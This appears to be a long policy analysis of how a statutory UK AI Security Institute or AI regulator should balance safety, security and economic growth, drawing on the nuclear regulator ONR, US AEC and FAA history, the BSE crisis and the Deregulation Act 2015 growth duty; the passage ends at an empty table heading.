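British law already gives one regulator separate safety and security purposes. The *Energy Act 2013* lists them among the five purposes of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), alongside health and safety on nuclear sites, safeguards (checks under international agreements) and transport. These purposes have been in force since April 2014. ONR is a public corporation, like Ofcom. The UK government's *ONR Policy Brief RA* says that an official report on the Fukushima disaster supported the case for a statutory regulator that could show its independence from organisations promoting nuclear energy.

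The Act defines each purpose. The safety purposes are about protecting people from radiation from nuclear sites, through how operators design and run installations, store nuclear matter and prepare for a leak. The security purposes are about protecting listed things such as civil nuclear sites, nuclear material, equipment, software and sensitive information against threats from people.

ONR's security purpose is "nuclear security", which is much narrower than "national security". It excludes sites that the government uses wholly or mainly for defence. Only one section in this part of the Act covers national security. It lets a minister give ONR a notice describing information about civil nuclear sites that needs protection on national security grounds, and protecting that information then becomes one of ONR's purposes. Ministers can therefore widen the security purposes a little without going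 back to Parliament, though they must consult ONR first. The section on nuclear safety contains no such power.

The *Energy Act 2013* names both safety and security as purposes, but they overlap. Its explanatory notes give the example of a rule about access to part of a nuclear site, which could exist for either purpose. The transport purposes combine safety and security in a single section, and the health and safety purposes include stopping people from unlawfully obtaining dangerous substances, which looks more like security. The two could also conflict, and the section that lists the purposes does not rank them. For example, a locked door keeps out thieves but slows down a fire crew.

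The Act does make it easier to see which purpose a rule serves. Ministers may make regulations for safety, security or transport, normally after consulting ONR, and must label any provisions that serve only security. A similar requirement would be useful in an AI Act. If the body had to record whether it was demanding a model for safety or for security, a minister or manager could less easily use security as a pretext for a demand that served safety or some other purpose.

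A single department is in charge of ONR, even though the regulator has both safety and security purposes. According to ONR's page *Working with government*, the energy department is responsible for policy on all five of ONR's purposes. Since August 2026 it has also handled ONR's grant and board appointments, which were previously handled by the Department for Work and Pensions. ONR alone makes regulatory decisions, and the Act limits what ministers can order it to do.

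This is good evidence that Parliament can write both purposes into one Act and that a regulator can work under them for more than a decade. It does not show that the nuclear industry is safer than it would have been with a single purpose.

The nuclear comparison is also weak because AI can be misused without being stolen. Someone who wants to misuse nuclear material generally has to steal it first, so security mostly means guarding it, whereas misusing an AI model may only require an account. If an AI Act copied the nuclear definitions, its security purpose would cover the theft of a model from a developer's computers, but it would not obviously cover a paying customer who asked the same model for help with a weapon. Open-weight models are harder still to address, because anyone can download and run them, and guarding them after release would not prevent misuse. The Act would have to name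 misuse expressly, under whichever purpose Parliament preferred.

### What the main proposals say

Most people who want a new law want a body to go with it, but they have very different harms in mind.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, addresses issues that Kyle's letter left out. The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator to protect people's rights, above all equality, privacy and the right to a remedy when something goes wrong. Its examples of harm include sexualised deepfakes, systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the rest according to risk. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports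 that the regulation would cover the whole AI supply chain, from developers to the organisations that use their systems.

The committee credits the government with important steps on national security risks, so the committee's proposed regulator would fill a gap that AISI has left. The committee does not say in its summary how far ministers could direct the new regulator. The government missed the two-month deadline for replying and had still not replied by 17 November.

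The AI (Regulation) Bill, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes first introduced in 2023, has the broadest purposes. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor risks across the economy. In his summary of the bill, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) lists safety as one of six principles, alongside transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) and inclusion. National security is not on the list. He also says the bill aims to strengthen innovation and investment.

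For a bill that creates a new authority, Holmes's gives ministers a lot of control. As introduced in 2023, it would let them amend the Authority's functions by regulations, or even dissolve it, after consulting whomever they thought appropriate. A future minister could change the Authority's remit as Kyle changed AISI's, with only the added steps of consulting and making regulations.

Other people doubt that a single AI regulator is a good idea. In the same Lords debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, said he would rather give existing regulators a duty to follow common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. Baroness Lloyd defended the government's view that most AI needs regulating where people use it, because each regulator knows its own sector. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that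 a single regulator of the underlying models could reduce the overall burden and fill gaps in the present system. Lloyd and Ritchie could both be right, because a hospital regulator is well placed to judge a diagnostic tool but has no way to find out whether the model behind it can also design a virus.

ControlAI wants to prevent catastrophe, but its two documents propose giving the power to different people. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator under the science department, which Burnham has since abolished. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, and large data centres and applications would need separate licences. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The brief does not specify who would appoint the board, or whether a minister could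 overrule it.

ControlAI's draft bill, by contrast, directly gives the secretary of state the powers to monitor computing resources and make rules for developers. Before making the rules, the minister would have to show Parliament which threats they addressed and what evidence supported them, then review that assessment at least every six months. This check is more demanding than the ones most ministers face when they make regulations, but a politician would still decide which abilities were dangerous.

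A ban on superintelligence has support in Parliament, though not from the government. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. Narayan has argued that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law is an obstacle. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can lawfully train models on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's work without permission are more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution.

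The Tony Blair Institute is the clearest of these groups on ministerial control. It wants AISI to be a statutory arm's-length body with "operational freedom and limited political control", working on risks to public safety. It accepts that frontier AI may threaten security, but advises the government not to describe AISI's role only in national security terms. It cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because it believes this government body was less effective for never gaining its planned independence.

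The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would spread the purposes over several laws. Its report has both safety and security in the title. The committee proposes five approaches that would work together, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, and criminal penalties for misusing models. The gaps it identifies include the lack of powers to obtain models and halt their deployment, and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. The report's summary does not specify which body should hold the new powers.

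The committee states that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts. This can be reconciled with the Tony Blair Institute's position, although the two sound like opposites. Ministers could decide how much risk is acceptable and publish their decision, while the body decides which models to test and reports what it finds. The arrangement would fail if ministers could also tell the body what not to investigate.

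### Do a tester and a regulator need different objectives?

There is a good case for keeping AISI, which investigates risks and advises, separate from any regulator, which would make demands of companies and punish those that ignore them. The Tony Blair Institute argues that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and that it would lose this trust if it became their regulator. The institute suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The guardian is independent of the health department by law and issues guidance on health data, but has no regulatory powers, which belong to the Information Commissioner's Office. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a similar, earlier plan by ministers to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

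The argument from trust looks weaker after September 2026, when two companies that had worked with AISI for years withheld models from it. The argument also has an internal difficulty, because the Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to share information with regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to their commitments. A cautious company will treat AISI's testers much like a regulator's inspectors once their findings can lead to a penalty. ONR regulates the nuclear industry and has technical expertise in the same organisation, but it depends much less on goodwill because it oversees a small number of licensed sites that cannot move abroad.

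If Parliament creates two bodies, their objectives should probably cover overlapping harms but require different things. A testing institute needs room to look into risks that may turn out to be nothing, since being wrong wastes some money and researchers' time. A regulator that is wrong may block a useful product or fine a company for no reason. The institute's objective could therefore be to understand serious risks from frontier AI and tell people about them, while the regulator's could be to reduce those risks, under a tighter definition that companies and judges could apply.

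The institute's purposes would have to be at least as wide as the regulator's. If the regulator had to protect users from serious psychological harm but the institute's Act mentioned only national security, the regulator would need evidence that the institute had no legal power to gather. It would have to build a second team of testers or rely on the developers' own results. Secrecy could also cause trouble, because a regulator that wants to stop a release has to give the company reasons and may have to defend them in court, which is much harder if the main evidence is classified.

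## Can one body promote an industry and keep it safe?

Safety and national security often call for the same tests, so one body can usually pursue both. Combining safety with promoting an industry is harder, because a safety finding can cost the industry money. The United States combined the two in nuclear power and aviation, and Britain did so in farming and food. All three arrangements ended in scandal and a change in the law. Economists can explain why this might happen even when everyone involved is honest.

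### Why effort moves to what people can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can then be the best contract, even if the tests measure basic skills well. Their other solution is to divide the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and someone else does the rest.

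Public bodies rarely pay bonuses of this kind, but their managers still face rewards and penalties. Biber (2009) points out in *Too Many Things to Do* that Congress can cut a US agency's budget or call its head to an unpleasant hearing, and that the president can remove political appointees. These tools are cruder than pay, but Biber still expects agencies to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even when officials are hard-working and independent of the industry.

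Suppose a body has ten staff, and its director divides them between promoting an industry and checking its products. The public needs both, so let the public benefit be the number of promoters multiplied by the number of checkers. The director cares about this benefit, but ministers also give her four points of credit for each promoter, because they notice new investment and cannot see the accidents that checking prevents. She chooses the split that gives the highest sum of public benefit and credit.

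| Promoters | Checkers | Public benefit | Director's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 28 | 49 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Five of each would be best for the public, but the director chooses seven promoters and three checkers. If the credit is c points for each promoter, she chooses 5 + c/2 promoters, so at ten points nobody is left to check. She would choose five of each if ministers gave no credit for promotion, or if they could recognise good checking and credited it equally. Two separate bodies with five staff each would also solve the problem, unless whoever set their budgets moved staff between them. That person is usually a minister, who also wants visible results.

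The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the two jobs competing for the same staff. Some jobs help each other. For example, if a promotional scheme attracted companies that then shared their test data, rewarding promotion could also improve the checking.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) reaches a related conclusion about officials who work for their reputations. Having several missions weakens their incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing. The paper also concludes that agencies with several missions get less autonomy. A long list of objectives in an AI Act could therefore make the body less effective and give ministers a reason to control it more closely.

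### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1954 to 1974

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly focused mostly on weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC to continue the weapons programme, "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy, and protect the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency. They wrote it for the AEC's successor as regulator, which had some interest in that conclusion, but the events they describe support it.

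In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that engineers had little experience with, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony.

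The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it secret. In August the commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin, provided the company resolved the safety questions before operating the reactor. One of the majority admitted that the commission would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program".

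The AEC behaved in much the same way 15 years later. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model was very different from a real reactor, so this did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even withheld information from its oversight committee. At the time, electricity companies wanted faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the fast breeder programme. The AEC had already diverted money to that programme from safety research on existing reactors, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff.

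Regulation also received little funding compared with development. In 1969, it received 3.8% of the AEC's combined funding for developing and regulating civilian reactors, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The share had risen to 14% by 1974, so Congress and the AEC were correcting the imbalance before the agency was split.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The NRC says it was "focused solely" on regulation from the start. Congress made this split mainly by moving functions between agencies, and left the safety provisions of the 1954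 Act in force.

The Senate committee also wanted the new regulator to have its own safety researchers. Under the original bill, it would have had to rely on outside contractors or on staff from the agency developing reactors.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the word "promoting"

Congress founded what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958. According to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, the agency had to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both development and safety, and also to promote, encourage and develop civil aviation. On 11 May 1996, a cargo-hold fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and the transportation secretary asked Congress to reconsider the agency's dual mandate.

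The Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996, which became law on 9 October, changed the list of things that the FAA must treat as being in the public interest. It removed "promoting" and put safety and security at the top as "the highest priorities in air commerce", but kept "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". The members of Congress who settled the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception that the FAA's jobs conflicted, and that they did not intend to change how it was organised or what it did. More than a decade later, Biber was still using the FAA as an example of an agency that had to balance growth and safety.

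### BSE and the Food Standards Act 1999

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after the interests of farmers and the food industry, and shared responsibility for food safety with the health department, though no single clause set out these two competing jobs. In November 1986 government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1988 ministers banned the feed that spread it, and in 1989 they banned the riskiest offal from human food. They also spent years assuring people that British beef was safe, and in May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

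On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told the Commons that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the human brain. The new form has killed 178 people in the UK.

Parliament passed the Food Standards Act in November 1999, and the Food Standards Agency opened the following April. The agency's main objective is "to protect public health from risks" connected with eating food, and otherwise to protect consumers' interests in relation to food. The Act gives it no objective to help farmers or food companies. The agency must still consider the likely costs and benefits before deciding whether to use a power, and ministers can direct it only in limited circumstances.

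### Did the double job cause the failures?

Other causes also contributed in all three cases. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. An agency concerned only with safety would also have struggled with this caseload and faced the same gaps in the science. Some of the pressure to build reactors came from Congress, where a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself narrowly failed in 1956. Removing the agency's promotional role would not have reduced that pressure.

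Congress did not split the AEC purely for safety. Nixon proposed a separate licensing agency during the energy crisis of 1973–74, presumably hoping it would approve plants faster.

In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. Walker and Wellock think the NRC's safety judgements were harder to override for the sake of development than the AEC's had been. That is an improvement, but giving a regulator a clear purpose does not ensure that it will notice warnings.

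The FAA's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. In 1988 accident investigators recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for cargo holds like the one on the ValuJet plane, but the FAA decided they were not worth the cost. A regulator with no promotional duty might have decided the same, since most have to consider costs. The new wording also did not prevent later failures. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a House of Representatives committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

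Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE, which reported in 2000, found that the agriculture ministry had not made a policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, and they reassured the public too much because they were anxious to prevent a panic. But the inquiry criticised officials for restricting information about the disease in early 1987, partly out of concern for exports. Commercial concerns therefore had some influence, but much of the harm came from a sincere mistake about the science.

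Famous failures also cannot show how often combined bodies fail, because few people write books about the ones that worked. The Cato Institute's review of *Structured to Fail*, a book by the public policy professor Christopher Carrigan, describes three other troubled regulators that had several duties: the US agency responsible for offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Federal Reserve before the financial crisis, and Japan's nuclear safety agency.

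A single-purpose safety body may ignore costs, since officials get blamed for an accident but not for a useful product that never appears. In 2024 Congress ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that its regulation should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. British ministers have made a similar complaint about the nuclear regulator ONR. The Food Standards Act deals with this problem quite well, because it makes considering costs part of how the agency pursues its health objective rather than a second objective.

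Safety regulators can also lose influence. In 2010 the coalition government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the health department, and some food labelling policy to the environment department. The agency kept its main objective but had fewer responsibilities.

Experts may also be scarce. In 1956, staff of the AEC's oversight committee considered separate agencies and advised against them, mainly because it would be difficult to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. A second AI body would have the same difficulty, as it would compete with AISI and the companies for a small number of specialists.

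The histories are fairly good evidence that a body given the job of promoting an industry will be slower to publish bad news about it, but much weaker evidence that taking that job away prevents accidents.

### What about a body that only tests and advises?

Some of this argument does not apply to AISI. It issues no licences, so it faces no pressure from applicants waiting for approval and cannot approve a product too early. A growth objective would do less direct damage to a body like AISI than it did to the AEC.

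But the AEC's worst conduct included withholding an expert report and hiding a test result, and a body that only tests models and issues no licences could do both. Such a body also decides which risks to look for, how long to spend on each model and how plainly to write its conclusions. Outsiders can judge few of these choices. They can count the models it has tested, but they can't tell from the count how thorough each test was.

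The closest historical equivalent to AISI is the AEC's panel of outside experts. It reviewed designs and gave advice, but it had no power to block a reactor and no duty to promote the industry. In 1956 the panel gave frank advice, which the AEC overrode and tried to keep private. The following year Congress established the panel in statute and required public hearings and the publication of the panel's reports on licence applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners the government-backed insurance that the agency wanted.

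A narrow objective would do more to protect the conclusions of AISI's scientists than to ensure that the public hears them. AISI now shares an office with a taskforce that promotes the use of AI, and both advise the same ministers. If those ministers can keep AISI's findings private, the conflict between promotion and safety remains at ministerial level.

Biber describes a model in which one agency can comment on another's decisions but not block them. The comments make a neglected goal harder for decision-makers to overlook, but their effect depends on how persuasive they are and how much political weight they carry. AISI does roughly this for ministers, which is a good reason to keep growth out of its objectives. Ministers have plenty of other advisers on growth. If AISI softened its account of a danger to allow for the economic benefits, ministers would unknowingly count those benefits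 twice.

Even a body whose only objective was safety would have some reason to please the industry. AISI needs companies' consent to test their models, and a harsh report might make a company less willing to share its next one. No wording of AISI's objectives would remove this problem, though a legal power to demand access to models would reduce it.

The argument also doesn't rule out every task that helps business. If AISI publishes a free tool for testing models, companies save money and AISI learns from how they use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for AISI to help build a British industry of testing and certification firms could work similarly, because better private testers would leave AISI's staff more time for the most dangerous models. But if ministers judged AISI by the number of firms it had helped or the number of certificates those firms had sold, its director would have the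 same reason to move staff as the director in the table.

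## What has the growth duty done to the regulators it covers?

Under the *Deregulation Act 2015*, dozens of British regulators must consider economic growth whenever they regulate, although few of them have the job of promoting an industry. This growth duty covers bodies as different as the Environment Agency, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the nuclear regulator ONR. It is much milder than the duty to encourage nuclear power that Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission. Ministers could apply the growth duty to a statutory AISI without a new Act of Parliament, so anyone drafting an AI bill needs to know what it has done elsewhere.

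### What the Act requires

Under section 108, anyone who exercises a regulatory function that ministers have chosen must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". As courts usually read such wording, a regulator has to consider growth properly but may then decide that something else matters more.

The section also requires a regulator to consider how important it is for growth that it acts only when needed, and proportionately. The regulator only has to consider this, so the section does not quite ban unnecessary action. In the introduction to the current guidance, the UK government's *Growth Duty* (2024), ministers put the point more strongly, telling regulators to "ensure any regulatory action they take is necessary and proportionate", but a judge would apply the weaker wording of the Act.

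Under section 109 of the Act, a minister specifies in an order which functions the growth duty covers. The Act itself does not name any regulators. The minister must first consult the people who exercise those functions and anyone else the minister thinks appropriate. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve a draft of the order. They can reject an order but not amend it, and they hardly ever reject one. An order cannot cover matters devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

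Section 110 lets ministers issue guidance on the duty, again after consultation and a vote in each House. Regulators must have regard to this guidance, and so to ministers' views on how to promote growth as well as to growth itself. The UK government says they may depart from the guidance if they properly conclude that a provision is irrelevant or that other considerations outweigh it, but they should record why.

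### Who has the duty

The coalition government announced the growth duty in December 2012 and three months later proposed applying it to 57 regulators, leaving out economic regulators such as Ofgem, which controls energy prices. Parliament passed the Act in March 2015, and the first order took effect on 29 March 2017. A second order added Ofcom, Ofgem and the water regulator Ofwat in May 2024. It did not extend the duty to the competition powers that all three share with the Competition and Markets Authority, or to Ofcom's functions in merger cases.

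It is hard to say exactly which bodies the growth duty now covers. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, asked the business department for a list and got 62 names. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) records that ten of the 62 replied that the duty did not apply to them, and one no longer existed. The department agreed with two of the ten. The other eight cases were still unresolved more than eight years after the first order, partly because governments had moved functions between bodies or abolished some bodies.

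The 2024 guidance came out in the same month as the second order. In it, ministers defined growth broadly, to cover the whole UK economy over the medium to long term. They listed seven drivers of growth, including innovation, skills and trade, and seven ways for regulators to behave, such as understanding business and working with other regulators. They also encouraged regulators to set themselves deadlines for approvals and to become more productive every year.

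Ministers wrote that the growth duty does not mean less regulation or excuse companies that break the rules, and that regulators are best placed to balance their own duties. But they also wrote that a regulator may use it to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that its other duties would have led it to discount. The duty could therefore allow a regulator with narrow purposes to make choices it otherwise would not, as well as obliging it to consider growth.

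### What regulators did about it

In July and August 2025 the National Audit Office surveyed the regulators on the department's list and received 56 replies. Forty (71%) reported doing something differently because of the duty. The auditors then asked those 40 what had changed, allowing multiple answers.

| Change | Share of the 40 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board meetings | 60% | 24 |
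| Changed governance arrangements | 38% | 15 |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% | 14 |
| Started a new activity | 35% | 14 |
| Introduced training | 35% | 14 |
| Introduced external reporting | 33% | 13 |
| Set up a new team | 15% | 6 |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% | 5 |
| Stopped an activity | 8% | 3 |

The headline figure of 71% is accurate, but it mostly covers meetings, criteria and training. Only about five regulators, 9% of those that replied, reported changing a regulatory decision. The true figure could be higher, because new criteria may change decisions without anyone noticing which ones, or lower, because the auditors relied on regulators' own accounts and did not check whether the changes had happened or worked.

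The timing of the survey makes it even harder to isolate the duty's effect. A few months earlier, in March 2025, the Treasury had published an action plan to make regulators less averse to risk, and the most important regulators had made 60 pledges under it. Regulators therefore had good reason to tell the auditors that they took growth seriously, and would have struggled to separate the effect of the 2017 duty from that of pressure from the chancellor at the time.

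The most striking example came from Ofgem, which told the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to bring forward an extra £28 billion of investment in large electricity transmission projects, so that new industrial users could connect to the grid. But Ofgem said only that the duty had contributed, and Britain had other strong reasons to expand its grid, including its carbon targets.

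In August 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office launched an online tool that writes privacy notices, which data protection law requires from organisations that hold personal data. By March 2025, businesses had used it to generate about 6,000 notices. The office estimated that the tool saved businesses £2.93 million in 2024–25. The tool also helped them obey the law, so the office did not have to weaken data protection to support growth.

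Nobody has published a clear case of a regulator that wanted to take a protective step but held back because of the growth duty. This may be because such cases are rare, or because a regulator would be unwise to publicise one.

The regulators named legislation and resources as the main obstacles to doing more for growth. Until 2025, for example, ministers had to legislate before a company could sell a new type of food that needed authorisation. The Food Standards Agency proposed replacing this step with a ministerial decision and an entry in an online register, and ministers changed the law. The growth duty may have encouraged the agency to seek this change, but it could not have removed the requirement.

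The business department considers ONR subject to the growth duty, yet ministers still plan a new law to let the regulator consider the wider benefits of nuclear power. Here too, at least in ministers' view, a general duty to think about growth had done little to widen what ONR could consider under the specific purposes in its own Act.

### Why nobody knows whether it worked

The Enterprise Act 2016 gave ministers the power to make regulators report every year on how they were performing the growth duty, but ministers have never used it. The National Audit Office found that the business department did not monitor what regulators were doing under the duty between 2017 and 2023.

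In May 2024 the department introduced a voluntary performance framework, a form on which regulators could describe their work on growth. By November only 18 of the 60 regulators that the department then considered subject to the duty had completed it. Their answers varied a lot in detail and contained few figures. It was also difficult to compare regulators because the form was so broad and their sectors so different. The Civil Aviation Authority has been unusually diligent in reporting on the duty. It began in 2020 and has published a separate report every year since 2023, while maintaining that safety and security remain its primary duties.

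Regulators appeared before select committees 1,084 times between January 2013 and December 2025, but only four of those hearings covered the growth duty.

The auditors concluded that they could not tell whether the duty had made a material difference to growth, because the government did not have the data. Nobody has measured whether the duty weakened protections either, which should trouble its critics. The reporting power has gone unused, so if Parliament wants to know what an AI body does with its objectives, it should require reports in the AI Act itself rather than leave the choice to ministers.

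The Commons Public Accounts Committee followed up the auditors' work in its June report, *Regulating for growth* (2026). According to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Regulating for growth* (2026), the committee found that the Treasury and the business department had not clearly defined the growth they wanted and had given regulators too little guidance on how much risk was acceptable. It also doubted the departments' strategy for cutting the administrative cost of regulation by £5.6 billion a year. A business minister had already conceded part of this in February, telling lawmakers that regulators needed more clarity from the government about how to help the economy grow (Hersey, 2026, *UK regulators too focused on risks rather than rewards*).

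The criticism about risk is the most relevant to frontier AI. The National Audit Office used mortgages to explain it. If a regulator relaxes affordability tests for borrowers, more people can buy homes, but more will lose them to repossession. A minister who asks only for more growth has not told the regulator how many repossessions to accept. Under a growth duty, an AI regulator would similarly know that ministers wanted companies to release useful models quickly, but not how likely a model could be to help someone build a weapon before the regulator should block its release.

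### Should Parliament make the duty stronger?

Ministers have decided to make growth central to regulators' remit. The UK government announced the plan in *Growth placed at the heart of regulators' remit* (October 2025) on behalf of Peter Kyle, the business secretary, who had renamed AISI eight months earlier. In May 2026 the plan became part of a proposed Regulating for Growth Bill, described in *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026).

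The bill would give leading regulators, including Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, "a clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth" without undermining their core functions. Ministers would gain the power to issue strategic steers that define what growth means for each regulator, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. The bill would also let ministers temporarily relax existing rules so companies could test new products, including AI products.

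That July, the government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) still described the bill as upcoming. In September the new chancellor, John Healey, promised powers to help businesses test and scale new technologies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026), which sounds like the second half of the bill.

The case for a stronger duty starts from the fact that a regulator can meet the present one by considering growth, recording that it has done so and changing nothing. A stronger duty could help officials who fear being blamed for an accident to justify accepting a reasonable risk. The survey offers modest support for this, because 53% of the 40 regulators that had acted on the duty found it helpful to have it in legislation. Some told the auditors that it had changed their culture and made them feel able to take decisions that favoured growth.

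Some MPs would go further and make growth an objective. In March 2025 the Labour MP Luke Murphy asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill that would do this for certain regulators. TheyWorkForYou's *Leave for Bill* (2025) records that MPs agreed without a vote. The lack of a vote is weak evidence of support for the idea, since MPs often let such bills begin and very few become law.

In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former business minister, argue more broadly that regulation costs Britain too much. They write that the number of UK regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000, and that the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as long on compliance, per employee, as medium-sized ones. They blame incentives, because governments are always under pressure to regulate and the costs fall on businesses, consumers and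 public services instead of on the budget of the department that wrote the rule.

Their remedies are mostly for ministers and departments. They want the government to measure the full cost of regulation and hold it flat across this Parliament, review expensive rules after ten years, and set up a strong unit at the centre of government to challenge new rules. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that the government has since restored a unit similar to the one they propose, the Better Regulation Executive, in November 2026 under William Sargent.

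Kingman and Vadera recommend that regulators have simpler duties, fewer functions and fewer staff. Their paper fits better with removing duties than with strengthening the growth duty, though people who worry about the cost of regulation could cite it in support of the latter.

In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) calls it "a little naïve" to expect much from an Act that tells regulators growth is now even more important. He thinks most of them already do what they can for growth, and could do more only with extra money or changes to their other duties. He reports that the business department once tried to count Natural England's duties and gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told him they had so many duties that they could do more or less what they wanted, because one duty or another would always justify it. Carr admits an interest, having spent three years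 developing proposals for a different bill on regulators.

The government could reply that it is proposing more than extra emphasis, because having to write reports and respond to a minister's steer would make it harder for a regulator to claim to support growth without acting on it. Carr argues that regulators become risk-averse over many years, through many well-meant initiatives, and that one document will rarely undo this. He accepts that a steer might help on particular issues, such as food safety.

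Other critics think the duty points regulators in the wrong direction. The Fairness Foundation's *Fair rules fair growth* criticises governments for putting short-term economic gains ahead of protections for workers and the environment. It proposes a "Fair Growth Duty" to streamline regulators' existing duties. From the other side, Centre Write's *The regulatory Growth Duty is hampering growth* calls the present duty "a farce" and a contradiction for bodies whose instinct is to enforce rules. It counts the Financial Conduct Authority among the regulators the duty should restrain, but the duty doesn't apply to the FCA, which has a separate growth objective in its own legislation.

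Ministers have tried to reassure the first group by promising that regulators will continue to put their core duties first. If growth gives way whenever it conflicts with safety or the environment, the bill's stronger duty will change little beyond paperwork and speed. If growth sometimes prevails, some people will lose protection, and ministers should explain who they are and how much they will lose.

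The record of the present duty suggests that ministers achieve more by changing the specific rule that hinders growth, as they did for new foods, than by asking a regulator to give growth more weight while the rule remains. The record doesn't establish whether a stronger duty would work.

### Would the duty reach a statutory AISI?

The growth duty cannot apply to AISI today because section 111 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* defines a regulatory function as one that exists "under or by virtue of an Act or subordinate legislation", and AISI has no such functions. An Act that established AISI in statute would remove this obstacle, but whether ministers could then apply the duty would depend on the tasks the Act gave AISI.

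The definition covers imposing requirements, restrictions or conditions on an activity, setting standards for it or giving guidance about it. It also covers work that relates to enforcing such rules, standards or guidance, or to securing compliance with them. The table applies the definition to tasks that Parliament might give an AI body. No court has considered these examples, and some of the answers are arguable.

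| Task | Regulatory function? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
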